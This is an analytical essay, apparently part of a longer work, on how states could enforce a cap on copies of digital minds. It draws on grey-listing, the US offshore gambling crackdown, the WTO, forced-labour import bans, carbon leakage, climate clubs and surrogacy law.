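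The study used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on mostly emerging and developing economies. Listed countries differ from others in many ways, and the data included 2,842 variables that might account for the difference. A statistical method called lasso selected the variables that best predicted inflows, then those that best predicted grey-listing. An ordinary regression that controlled for both sets estimated the effect of the listing itself. The main estimate runs from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after. With one quarter on each side, the fall is only 4.8%.

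Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a much smaller fall of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $26–52 million in the same example. They object that countries are listed for weaknesses that may deter investors anyway, and that banks often react during the long evaluation, before any announcement. They therefore tried to isolate the added effect of the formal listing, which explains part of the gap between the two estimates. The IMF estimate also rests on few cases, since only 28 of the 81 countries in its main sample had ever been listed and under 1% of the observations came from a listing.

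Earlier studies disagreed as well. Kida and Paetzold cite one that found a 7–10% drop in the number of payments sent to listed countries, and another that found little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007. The second finding should concern capping states, because copy havens would probably resemble tax havens more than they resemble the average developing country. Lagarda and Verastegui also found that the effect was concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

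Grey-listing seems to have lasting effects, which might deter a government from becoming a haven. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that countries recover only 40–70% of the lost inflows when they leave the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

Banks would need a reason to act on a grey list of copy havens. They avoid FATF-listed countries partly because their own regulators can fine them for handling the proceeds of crime. The earnings of a copy that is legal in the haven are not proceeds of crime unless the capping states pass a law that treats them as such.

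### Offshore gambling after 2006

The closest precedent for cutting off payments to a legal foreign business is the American campaign against online gambling. The Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda began licensing gambling sites in 1996, and by 2005 the worldwide industry was earning about $13 billion a year, half of it from Americans, according to *Risky Business* (Laffey 2008). The US Justice Department held that the sites broke a 1961 law against taking sports bets by wire across borders, even if their owners and servers were abroad.

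Prosecuting individuals did not close the gambling sites. Jay Cohen, who ran an Antiguan-licensed betting company, went home to the United States to fight the charges and spent two years in jail. His company was still in business almost a decade after the indictment. Officials then pressured card companies, and some stopped accepting gambling payments. Players switched to e-wallets, online accounts they could fund from a bank and use to pay a casino.

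Meanwhile, 14 online gambling firms that served Americans had listed their shares in London. The largest, PartyGaming, was briefly worth more than British Airways. In the summer of 2006, American police arrested executives of two of these firms while they changed planes. That autumn, Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which prohibits gambling businesses from accepting payments for illegal online bets and requires regulators to write rules making banks block such payments.

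PartyGaming announced that it would stop taking American players before the president had signed the Act, and the other listed firms followed. Gambling and the Law puts the loss in their market value at $8 billion in one day. PartyGaming's shares fell by 58%. Banks didn't have to comply with the blocking rules until 2010, so fear of prosecution and of losing a stock-market listing drove these firms out.

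Privately owned firms had less to fear, and Card Player reports that two of them, PokerStars and Full Tilt, picked up the players PartyGaming had left behind. Batt (2021) found that offshore gambling continued largely without interruption until 15 April 2011, when federal officials shut down the main poker sites. Prosecutors accused the sites' operators of tricking banks by disguising bets as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls from invented online shops. PokerStars left the American market and later agreed to pay $731 million to settle the case. Smaller offshore sites kept taking American bets.

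The events of 2011 suggest that prohibition can work against a large company, although Laffey had concluded in 2008 that it doesn't work. It took almost five years and a criminal case in addition to the payments law. During that time, the Act mainly moved business from firms that published their accounts to firms that didn't. A ban on paying for forbidden copies might do the same, with Marlow's investors selling their shares and an obscure private company running the copies.

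The effect would also depend on the kind of customer. Most buyers of translations are businesses with accounts and auditors, and they would probably obey a ban as readily as PartyGaming did. Someone who pays $20 a month for a companion is more like a poker player. That person could also pay in cryptocurrency, which did not exist in 2006 and does not require a bank.

### Antigua's victory at the World Trade Organization

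Antigua responded in 2003 by complaining to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that American laws broke a US promise to open its market to foreign gambling services. The WTO's appeal judges agreed in 2005. They accepted that a country may restrict gambling to protect public morals, but ruled that the United States had not shown that it applied its rules equally, because another law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races.

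Capping states could face the same problem. If they barred a haven's translators on moral grounds while letting a favoured domestic industry exceed the cap, the haven could cite the exemption as evidence of protectionism.

When the United States didn't change its laws, Antigua asked for permission to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. The United States put the damage at about $500,000. In *United States* (2007), the WTO arbitrator had to work out how much of Antigua's decline was due to American enforcement. On one consultancy's figures, Antigua's share of global online gambling revenue had fallen from about 50% in 2001 to 7% in 2006. Antigua blamed the United States and said that operators had moved to places they thought American prosecutors were less likely to target. But other countries in the region had gained revenue over the same years, even though the payment restrictions could affect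 their operators too. The arbitrator attributed the loss partly to competition and partly to American measures.

The award was $21 million a year. Antigua buys too little from the United States for a tariff to hurt, so the arbitrator let it suspend American intellectual-property rights instead, for example by allowing people to copy American films without paying. Antigua has never used this right. New (2014), in *Bark But No Bite?*, observed that Antigua complained loudly but did not threaten to use it. Antigua depends on the United States for much of its trade and has tried to negotiate. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) reported an American offer of about $2 million, against losses that Antigua put at more than $200 million. The Jamaica Observer (2025) reported that American officials called Antigua's demands extreme and said WTO rules don't provide for cash payments. By August 2026 the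 United States was still refusing to pay (Wilkinson 2026, *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming*).

A small copy haven could therefore win a trade case against a large capping state and still lose access to that state's market. It might not get a final ruling today, because the United States has blocked the selection of new WTO appeal judges for six years, most recently for the 100th time, as Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports.

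### Import bans on goods made with forced labour

Banks can block payments only if they know which companies to target. A capping state could instead restrict what the copies make, as governments already do with goods made by forced labour. The United States has banned such imports since 1930, but customs officers had to find evidence about factories they couldn't visit. China does not allow independent inspections in Xinjiang, where it has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and moved others into state-run work programmes.

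Congress responded with the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which has applied since June 2022. Under the Act, customs officials presume that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on an official list, involves forced labour. An importer can overturn the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, a demanding legal standard. Importers usually try instead to show that their goods have no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company, for example by tracing a shirt's cotton back through the mill and the gin to the farm.

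By August 2025 customs officers had stopped about 16,700 shipments worth almost $3.7 billion, and had refused entry to more than 10,000 of them. The stopped shipments made up roughly 0.04% of the value of goods the United States imported over those three years, though this leaves out goods that companies stopped ordering because of the law. By value, most of the stopped shipments came from South-East Asia rather than directly from China, because solar panels and electronics assembled there can contain material from Xinjiang.

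The European Union's version puts the burden of proof on officials.

| | American law on Xinjiang | EU forced-labour regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | June 2022 | 14 December 2027 |
| Goods covered | Anything with a part from Xinjiang or a listed company | Any product made with forced labour, anywhere in the world |
| Who must prove the case | The importer | The authorities, who may rely on the available facts if a company won't cooperate |
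| Result | Customs refuses entry | The company must withdraw the product from sale |

The EU has no enforcement figures yet because officials can't issue bans before the end of 2027. Its rule is fairer to an innocent company, but it might be very hard to use against a government that hides the evidence. A copy haven could hide evidence just by refusing to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

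Even the American law doesn't require a manufacturer to stop using Xinjiang cotton. The manufacturer can use cotton from elsewhere in the goods it sells to Americans and Xinjiang cotton in the goods it sells to everyone else. Marlow could similarly use its 100 permitted copies for customers at home and the other 900 for customers abroad.

### Proving who made a translation

A capping state could follow the American approach and presume that forbidden copies made any translation bought from a company in the haven. Marlow would then have to prove that a permitted copy or a human had made it. Officials wouldn't have to count copies in a country they couldn't enter, but the rule would also shut out the haven's human translators unless they could prove they were human.

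The first obstacle is that these bans cover goods. In 2015 an American appeals court ruled in a case about ClearCorrect, whose staff in Pakistan designed teeth-straightening devices on computers and sent the files to Texas for 3D printing. The court held that a trade agency's power over imported "articles" covered only physical things, so the agency couldn't block the files. The forced-labour ban of 1930 is in the same Act as that power and also refers to goods and articles. A ban on the work of forbidden copies would need a new law that covered services and data.

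The second obstacle is tracing products to their origin. Cotton takes up water and minerals from the place where it grows, so a laboratory can compare the chemistry of a shirt with samples from Xinjiang. A translation contains no such chemical evidence of where it was made. A developer can add a hidden statistical pattern, called a watermark, to a mind's writing, but a haven company would have no reason to add one, and paraphrasing can remove it. Text also doesn't have to pass through customs. A buyer could receive it by email, or have an employee in a third country read it aloud over the phone.

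Marking permitted work would be easier than detecting forbidden work. The capping state could give each licensed copy a secret digital key to sign its work, and forbid businesses to buy unsigned translations. Marlow might then have its 100 licensed copies sign work by the other 900, as a mill might mix Xinjiang cotton with cotton from elsewhere. To limit this, officials could let each key sign only as much as one copy can produce. If that were 20 million words a year, Marlow's 100 keys could cover 2 billion words. The 600 copies that serve its customers at home would produce 12 billion, so Marlow could not sell five-sixths of their work there.

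That scheme depends on a good estimate of what one copy can do. If the cap counted copies and ignored their speed, Marlow's 100 licensed copies could legitimately write all 12 billion words by running at six times the usual speed. A generous limit would let firms launder forbidden work, while a strict one would punish honest firms with unusually good translators.

These restrictions would be almost impossible to apply to some work. Customs officers can refuse a shipment of steel, but advice is harder to trace. If a copy in the haven advised an engineer on how to strengthen a bridge, she could use the idea in her own drawing, and nobody could tell from the finished bridge who had thought of it.

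### How havens and their allies could respond

Governments that object to foreign sanctions can order their companies to ignore them. The European Union has had such a law, called a blocking statute, since 1996. In 2018 it extended the law to cover sanctions on Iran that the United States was restoring, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States. Telekom Deutschland, for example, cancelled the phone contracts of an Iranian bank's Hamburg branch. The contracts brought in about €2,000 a month, while the company's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that the bank could rely on the blocking statute, but that national judges must consider whether obeying it would cost the company too much.

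A haven could also try to move money through channels that the capping states don't control. Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX in 2019 to help Europeans trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023. Companies were afraid of losing American business if they used it. China's payment network is much larger and could be more useful to a haven that traded mainly with China.

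Retaliation can expose a company to penalties whether it obeys a ban or breaks it. In February 2025 China put PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, on its list of "unreliable entities" after accusing it of boycotting Xinjiang cotton, which American law penalised companies for importing. A chipmaker or bank told to stop dealing with a haven under China's protection might face the same choice.

Secondary sanctions can still affect a great power for a time. In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's war industry. Many Chinese banks delayed or refused payments from Russia, and China's exports to Russia in March and April 2024 were lower than a year earlier. Traders then turned to smaller banks and middlemen. Russia also kept exporting oil, largely through the shadow fleet.

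If the United States were the haven, most of these tools would be unavailable. No bank could give up access to dollars to comply with a group of capping states, and the largest card networks are American companies. The United States could also retaliate, as it threatened to over the minimum tax. In December 2025 it barred a former European commissioner, Thierry Breton, and four other Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American internet platforms to censor speech.

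The capping states would still decide what their own residents could buy. They could require signed translations from American companies as well as island ones, and any company that didn't comply would lose those sales. Marlow would weigh that loss against what it earned elsewhere, so the rule's effect would depend on how much of the world's demand came from the capping states.

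## How much of the world a cap must cover

How much of the world a cap must cover depends on what the copies outside it do to the people or minds it is meant to protect. A cap that covers one country is enough for some purposes, but for others, a cap that covers 99% of the world's copies could fail within a few years.

### Coverage by purpose

Suppose the world would have 1 billion running copies without a cap, 700 million of them in a group of states that then adopts a cap. The cap allows 100 million of those copies and prevents the other 600 million. Owners then run 120 million of the prevented copies in havens, and 30 million of these sell their work to customers in the capping states. One large country hosts 100 million of the copies in havens, and small havens host the other 20 million.

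| Purpose of the cap | Haven copies that undermine it | What the cap must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent bad lives | All 120 million, if their lives are bad | Everywhere that could host copies |
| Protect wages | The 30 million that sell to the capping states | The markets where the protected workers sell |
| Protect votes and benefits | None, unless a capping state recognises them | States that recognise one another's residents |
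| Keep any state from outgrowing the rest | The 100 million in the large country, plus those it already had | Every state big enough to pull ahead |

A cap meant to prevent bad lives still does some good with partial coverage, unless havens treat copies much worse than the capping states would have. If one in five of the copies it blocks ends up in a haven instead, the cap does more harm than good when life there is more than five times as bad as it would have been in the capping state.

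A single country could protect its translators by barring foreign copies from its market, if it could enforce the ban. Protecting engineers is harder, because a ban on the copies' services doesn't keep out the machines that foreign firms make with their help. A German manufacturer limited to ten copies may compete with a foreign one that employs ten thousand. The cap would then have to cover the countries that make competing goods, or Germany would have to tax those goods.

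Copies abroad affect a capping state's elections and benefits only if that state admits them, but states that share rights are exposed to one another's decisions. EU citizens who live in another member country can vote in its local elections. Many decisions in the EU's Council also need the support of governments representing 65% of the Union's population. If one member registered 50 million copies as citizens and the Union counted them, that member would gain power over the others without any copy crossing a border.

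States might also adopt a cap as a kind of arms control, to stop any one state from gaining a decisive lead in workers, researchers or soldiers. Twenty small havens with 5 million copies each might not threaten anyone, while one country with 100 million could. That country would pose the same danger even if it let only its own residents run copies.

### Leakage in numbers

For any purpose that depends on the total number of copies, the effect of a cap follows from a simple formula:

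net reduction = (1 − leakage) × copies prevented.

In the example, leakage is 120 million out of 600 million, or 20%, so the world has 480 million fewer copies (0.8 × 600 million) than it would have without the cap. The formula leaves out the 300 million copies that would have run outside the capping states anyway.

No cap on digital minds exists, so nobody can measure leakage from one, but economists have estimated leakage from climate policy, which is similar. When a country charges its industries for emitting carbon dioxide, some production moves to countries that don't. If the policy cuts emissions by 100 tons at home and raises them by 20 tons abroad, carbon leakage is 20%.

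Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed schemes that make companies hold permits for their emissions. Across 25 modelling studies, leakage estimates ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. A negative figure means that emissions abroad fell too, for instance because cleaner technology spread. At 27% leakage, the cap in the example would reduce the number of copies worldwide by 438 million.

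Studies of real schemes have found smaller shifts in trade. Chen and colleagues pooled three of them and found no statistically significant effect. Most such studies cover the early years of the European scheme, when governments gave vulnerable industries generous free permits. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, examines 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. It finds a median leakage rate of about 3% but an average of 14%, because some sectors and countries, including small open economies, have much higher rates.

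The evidence that investment moves is stronger. Chen and colleagues found a significant effect across four studies, and research on French and German firms suggests the effect is larger in industries that can relocate easily. Investment also moved away from China's pilot schemes, even though the carbon price there averaged about $5 a ton. Investment is probably the better guide to where copies would run, because an owner facing a cap could build the next data centre abroad and leave the old one where it is.

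Copies might well leak abroad more than carbon emissions do, because a translation costs almost nothing to send, while cement is expensive to ship. A cement maker can also keep producing at home if it pays the carbon price, but a cap of 100 bars Marlow, the invented translation firm, from running nine-tenths of its copies at home at any price. A shortage of chips in the haven would reduce this leakage.

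Some leakage would happen even if no owner moved. In climate models, a country that burns less coal lowers the world price of coal, so other countries burn more. A cap would similarly reduce demand for chips in the capping states. Chips would become cheaper elsewhere, so owners not covered by the cap could afford to run more copies.

Wider coverage prevents more copies and leaves fewer places for them to go. Chen and colleagues estimate that leakage falls by 4.7 percentage points for each additional 10% of world emissions that a scheme covers. Suppose the same held for copies, and a cap prevented 80% of those it covered. If it covered half of the world's billion copies and leakage was 27%, the net reduction would be 292 million. Raising coverage to 80% of the world's copies, a 60% increase, would cut leakage to about 13% and nearly double the net reduction, to 557 million.

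Which states join also matters. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the European Union's effort. Similarly, adding one state with many data centres to a cap on copies would reduce leakage far more than adding a hundred states with none.

### What border charges add

A border charge makes importers pay for the carbon that a foreign factory emitted. If making a ton of steel released 2 tons of carbon dioxide and the home carbon price is $80 a ton, the importer pays $160. In *The global effects of carbon border adjustment mechanisms*, Clausing, Colmer and colleagues (2025) list three motives for such charges: to help regulated firms compete at home, to reduce leakage and to encourage other countries to tax carbon. In *The State of BCAs 2025*, the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) expected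 the EU's charge to be fully operational by 2026 and Britain's by 2027. The institute's next review, *The State of Border Carbon Adjustments 2026*, describes the effects on trade as moderate overall but uneven across trading partners.

In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, a border charge lowers leakage by about 8 percentage points. In the example, a cut of that size, from 27% to 19%, would raise the net reduction from 438 million copies to 486 million. The gain is worthwhile, but most of the leakage would remain.

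Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, worked out the best that border charges could do. In their model, each country first sets the carbon tax that suits its own interests. Adding ideal border taxes then reduces world emissions by a further 1.3%. This is only 3.4% of what the best worldwide carbon tax would achieve. They give three reasons, and each has a counterpart for copies:

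- **Averages:** Officials charge firms according to their industry's national average, so a single firm gains nothing by polluting less. Officials who couldn't count Marlow's copies would also have to use an average for the haven, and Marlow would gain nothing by running fewer.
- **Untraded goods:** Much of the world's pollution comes from things that nobody exports. In the example, 90 million of the 120 million haven copies never sell to the capping states.
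- **Prices:** Border taxes make fuel cheaper in countries without a carbon tax, and people there use more of it. The same could happen with chips.

A border charge on work done by copies would therefore help a cap meant to protect wages much more than one meant to limit the number of copies in the world.

### How fast a small haven could catch up

The leakage formula describes a single moment, but copies can be made from copies, so a small haven may grow into a large one. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) suggests that a population of uploads might double in days or less.

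Suppose the capping states hold their population steady, a haven starts with a fraction *f* of it, and the haven's population doubles every *d* years. After *t* years, the haven's population is *f* × 2^(*t*/*d*) times that of the capping states. The two are equal when 2^(*t*/*d*) = 1/*f*, which gives

*t* = *d* × log₂(1/*f*).

| Haven's starting share | Doubling every month | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 2 years |
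|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 months | 1.7 years | 6.6 years |
| 1% | 7 months | 3.3 years | 13 years |
| 0.1% | 10 months | 5 years | 20 years |
| One in a million | 20 months | 10 years | 40 years |

Tighter coverage adds little delay. If the capping states closed havens that held half of the escaped copies, the rest would need one more doubling to catch up. At six months per doubling, going from 99% coverage to 99.9% gains the capping states about 20 months. Slowing the haven's growth adds much more, since the delay is proportional to the doubling time *d*.

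Letting the capped population grow would help only a little unless it grew nearly as fast as the haven's. If the capped population doubled every *D* years, the haven would catch up in log₂(1/*f*) / (1/*d* − 1/*D*) years. If *D* is five years, a haven that starts at 1% and doubles every six months catches up after 3.7 years instead of 3.3.

Doubling every six months means growing fourfold in a year, which is plausible for a haven that can buy all the chips it wants, since the world's capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year. A haven under a complete chip embargo would have to rely on better software. If software alone lets the same chips run 1.4 times as many copies each year, as assumed earlier, the haven's population would double only every two years, and it would need 13 years to catch up from 1%.

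A haven could also run out of customers. If the countries outside the cap had work for only 50 million copies, a haven that hosted copies for profit would stop there. Bostrom, like Hanson, expected unlimited copying to drive incomes down until copies could no longer afford to reproduce often. A government that wanted copies for its army or laboratories might keep making more anyway, because it wouldn't need each copy to cover its own costs.

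A cap that covers nearly the whole world therefore only delays growth in the number of digital minds, unless a shortage of chips or customers limits how many the haven can run. The delay could still be useful if the capping states used it to persuade the haven to join.

### Whether a lasting cap needs a single world order

Bostrom took the growth problem further and argued that it may defeat any state that limits itself when others don't. In his paper on evolution among future minds, he worries mainly that the minds that spread fastest may lack what makes life worthwhile. In one scenario, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until nobody conscious is left. In another, they remain conscious but do nothing except work.

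Bostrom saw no practical or ethical way to prevent efficient, joyless minds from ever arising, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Society would instead have to change which kinds of mind prosper, for example by taxing these minds and subsidising others. One country could do this within its borders, but competition would resume between countries unless the policy also made that country as productive as possible. Countries that cared only about output would outgrow it, and it might abandon the policy even earlier if it foresaw this.

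The conclusion was that only a "singleton" could keep evolution under control. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a world government, a stable alliance of great powers, or a moral code that everyone accepted and enforced.

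A cap on copies looks like the sort of self-restraint that would fail under this argument, but the argument is conditional. Bostrom claimed only that nobody should be confident that evolution won't go badly by default. The argument also assumes that restraint puts a state at a competitive disadvantage. If mindless software could do most work as well as a copy, a state could cap copies, fill its data centres with that software and lose almost nothing. Bostrom's scenario of mindless modules even implies that such software might outcompete copies.

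*Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a blog post by the cryptographer Wei Dai responding to Hanson, lists ways humanity might avoid a future of subsistence incomes. One reverses Bostrom's assumption by making population control an advantage. In this scenario, a nation's power depends on having the right mix of people and machines, so a nation that let its population grow without limit would spend too much on people and fall behind. Hanson was unimpressed and told Dai to learn more about the economics of growth. For copies, the idea works only if running minds on chips is less useful to a state than running something else on them.

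Dai's more direct alternative to a singleton is "strong security". If defence were much easier than attack, as it might be between states with nuclear weapons, a nation could limit its own population and still hold off invaders and would-be immigrants from crowded countries that had outgrown it.

Hanson replied that this might keep the typical income high inside the nations that limited themselves, but not in the world as a whole. If nine such nations had 50 million comfortable inhabitants each, and a tenth nation had 5 billion copies living at subsistence, more than nine-tenths of the world's minds would be poor. A later commenter accepted this and said that strong security would have to be combined with something that led most nations to adopt controls. Without strong security, the commenter added, every nation would have to agree, which is much less likely.

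Specifying the cap's purpose resolves most of the disagreement. Strong security is enough for a state that wants to protect its own elections and safety net, and it removes much of the reason to fear a larger neighbour. But security does nothing for the 5 billion copies, so Hanson's reply is decisive if the cap is meant to help them.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi treats these as two of three ways to stop competition from deciding the future. The three are a world government, strong coordination among many states, and a strong advantage for defence. Assadi thinks competition will decide the future if all three fail. Someone who gives each a 30% chance of working, assuming the ones before it have failed, should therefore put the chance that competition decides the future at at least 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

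Assadi also notes that modern states keep many costly restrictions, such as limits on nuclear power, without being outcompeted. This suggests that Bostrom's "long run" could take a long time to arrive, at least while states are rich and technology changes too quickly for any one way of life to win. A population of copies that doubles every few months could make it arrive much sooner.

A singleton would solve the haven problem because nowhere would be outside its law, but Bostrom acknowledged how dangerous that could be. People can flee a bad state, copy the institutions of a better one or hope that a rival overtakes it, but they could do none of these under a bad singleton. Anyone who thinks some caps would be unjust has the same reason to want a few places that a cap doesn't reach.

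### Why states stay out of treaties

A treaty with many members could cover most of the world without a world government, but states have a reason not to join. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) shows how strong that reason is for climate treaties. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to other countries. In a simple model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon multiplied by the country's share of the world economy. If ten equal countries each do this, the price everywhere is a tenth of what it should be. With countries of their actual sizes, the average price is about 12% of what it should be.

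The economist Scott Barrett studied which environmental treaties can enforce themselves, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving and the members together do better than they would without the treaty. According to Nordhaus's summary, such treaties tend to attract few members or require little of them. A country that leaves a large group saves the whole cost of its own cuts and still gets nearly all the benefit of everyone else's. In Nordhaus's version of the model, only groups of two or three members are stable, and ten equal countries would form five pairs and reach a fifth of the right carbon price. Barrett also reviewed existing treaties and found that the few that changed behaviour much included penalties in other areas, such as limits on trade.

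How far this applies to a cap again depends on its purpose. A state that caps copies to protect its own elections keeps the whole benefit and needs no treaty. If the aim is to prevent suffering or preserve a balance of power, all states share the benefit, and each would prefer that the others bear the burden of capping.

Staying out of a cap could also be more tempting than staying out of a climate treaty, because the holdout can sell hosting to customers in the states that joined. As more states join, fewer havens compete for these customers and each can charge more, so the last haven would gain the most from staying out.

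### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 overcame this problem. It limits CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has joined it. Assadi cites the campaign against CFCs as an example of successful coordination without a world government.

Article 4 of the protocol made staying out expensive. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. They also agreed to restrict imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could escape the ban by showing that it obeyed the limits. When the protocol had few members, a country outside it could still trade freely with most of the world. Each new member left fewer countries to trade with on those terms, which increased the pressure to join.

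Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply and money from a fund that richer members paid into. Substitutes for CFCs turned out to be affordable. These advantages make it hard to tell how much of the success came from the trade ban, especially since members rarely had to use it once nearly everyone had joined.

States with a cap could adopt a similar trade ban by refusing to sell chips to non-members or to buy work done by their copies. Banning chip sales would resemble the Montreal Protocol's ban on trading CFCs with non-members, because inspectors can find both chips and CFCs. The copies' work is more like a circuit board that was cleaned with CFCs but contains none. The protocol required its members to consider banning such goods too, and in 1993 they concluded that this wasn't feasible.

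### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposed a broader penalty. Members of a "climate club" would agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not making them caused pollution. The tariff is meant to get governments to join, whereas a border charge is meant to correct the price of particular goods.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model with 15 regions, each of which joins only if it expects to gain. The table shows the choice facing the United States if the carbon price is $25 a ton and all other rich countries have joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

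| | Stay out | Join | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | +7.0 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | −8.6 | +35.5 | +44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States does better by letting other countries cut their emissions, but a tariff would reduce its trade if it stayed out. If it joins, it also profits from charging the tariff to the countries that remain outside. Members therefore have a reason to impose the tariff as they threatened, whereas most sanctions hurt the states that impose them.

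Nordhaus ran the model for four carbon prices and for tariffs from 0% to 10%. No region joined without a tariff. At $25 a ton, a 3% tariff secured all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5% tariff secured nearly all of them. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff didn't get every region to join. Cutting emissions that far cost so much that many regions preferred to pay the tariff, and at medium tariffs the average carbon price was lower than when the club asked for $50.

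The model assumes that non-members don't retaliate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour allowed for retaliation and still found that a club could get every country to join if it chose its carbon price carefully. A club started by the European Union and the United States could demand up to $53 a ton, which would cut world emissions by 18.6%. If China was also a founder, the limit rose to $89 and the cut to 28%. Trade restrictions reduced emissions far more when used as a threat to make governments join than when used to tax goods. Depending on its founders, a club achieved 33–68% of the ideal reduction, while border taxes achieved 3.4%.

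Both results come from models in which governments calculate their economic interests correctly and ignore everything else. No group of states has tried such a tariff. Nordhaus thought it would conflict with existing trade law and wanted governments to amend the law first. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) instead proposes a club designed to comply with existing rules. Developing countries with low emissions could join with a later deadline or face lower tariffs, but the largest emitters would get no concessions.

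A club for capping copies would have the most trouble with states that earn a lot from hosting relative to their other trade. Suppose a small island earns $500 million a year from hosting and exports $2 billion of other goods to the club. Even if its exporters bore the whole cost of a 5% tariff, they would lose only $100 million. The tariff would have to reach 25% to cancel the gain. A larger country with the same hosting income and $400 billion of exports to the club would lose $20 billion at 5%, and would probably join.

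That comparison holds only while the larger country's hosting business is small. If copies came to do much of that country's work, giving them up could cost it far more than any tariff, as with the carbon price of $100. A club would therefore be more likely to recruit large countries before they depended on copies. The lesson about ambition also applies to caps, since a generous cap that nearly every state accepts could leave the world with fewer copies than a strict one that drives the largest states away.

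### Thresholds for entry into force

States may hesitate to join early because they would bear the burdens of a cap while most of the world stayed outside it. Treaties often deal with this by taking effect only once enough states have ratified them. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from states that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, needed ratification by 55 states, including rich and former communist countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

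A threshold protects the first states to sign, but it also gives large states a veto. After the United States refused to ratify Kyoto, the protocol could not reach its 55% threshold without Russia, and it took effect only in 2005, after Russia ratified it. The treaty banning all nuclear tests is stricter, requiring ratification by 44 named countries. It opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force because several of those countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

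A threshold based on how many states join would mean little for a treaty capping copies, since most states have few advanced chips. Counting computing power would make more sense, but about 72% of the capacity added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. With a threshold of two-thirds of that total, the treaty could not take effect without the United States but could without China. Only a threshold above 90% would require both.

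A cap meant to protect wages could start with much less of the world covered, because its members would mainly need to control their own markets. States that feared being outgrown would want both great powers to join before they gave up any copies. They might insist that the treaty name both powers and take effect only after they ratified it. The treaty might then never take effect, and a similar requirement has kept the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from entering into force.

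## Copies made lawfully abroad, and the case for leaving havens open

Suppose nobody catches the Italian upload who went to a haven, paid a company to make nine copies of her, and came home. A few years later one of the nine, Lucia, asks to move to Milan. The company broke none of the haven's laws when it made her, but Italy's cap allows her original no copies.

If Italy refuses Lucia, she suffers for a decision someone made before she existed. If Italy accepts her, her original gets a copy in Milan after all, and other Italians learn that they can get around the cap by travelling abroad.

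Italy could answer differently depending on whether she asks to run on an Italian server, to work in Italy, or to have the law recognise her as a person who can own property and sign contracts. States turn away foreign workers every day, and a refusal would leave her no worse off if the haven treats her well. Letting her in and then denying that she is a person would be much harsher, because an employer could refuse to pay her and no court would hear her complaint.

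### Children born to surrogates abroad

European judges have faced a similar dilemma over surrogacy. The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Mennesson v. France* (2014). Dominique and Sylvie Mennesson, a French couple, went to California, where a surrogate carried embryos made from Dominique's sperm and a donor's eggs. She gave birth to twins in 2000, and a Californian court declared the couple the twins' legal parents. France prohibits surrogacy, and in 2011 its highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, ruled that the twins' American birth certificates could not be entered in the French register.

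This left the twins without legal parents under French law. Their claim to French nationality was uncertain. They could inherit from their mother only if she named them in her will, and they would then be taxed as strangers. France penalised only the twins, who had no say in the matter, because an investigating judge had closed the criminal case against their parents on the grounds that surrogacy was legal in California.

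An adviser to the Cour de cassation had also pointed out that if refusing to register the twins hardly affected the family, then registering them could hardly threaten French principles. But if the refusal did serious damage, it was difficult to reconcile with the family's rights.

The European court accepted that France could try to deter its citizens from using surrogates abroad. It also found no violation of the family's right to a life together, since all four lived in France much as other families do. But it ruled unanimously that France had violated the twins' right to respect for their private life, which includes their identity as their parents' children. It gave special weight to the fact that French law did not recognize a legal tie between the twins and even their biological father.

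The ruling left France free to keep its ban. Of the 35 other European states the court surveyed, 11 allowed or tolerated surrogacy, and 24 seemed to offer some way of recognising children born through it abroad. So at least 13 states seemed to recognise families that their own law did not clearly allow people to form at home.

Later cases tested how much recognition a state owes. Most of the cases below come from the European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Gestational surrogacy* (2023).

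| Case | What the state did | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *D. and Others v. Belgium* (2014) | Kept a baby out until the couple proved their tie to the child | Complaint rejected |
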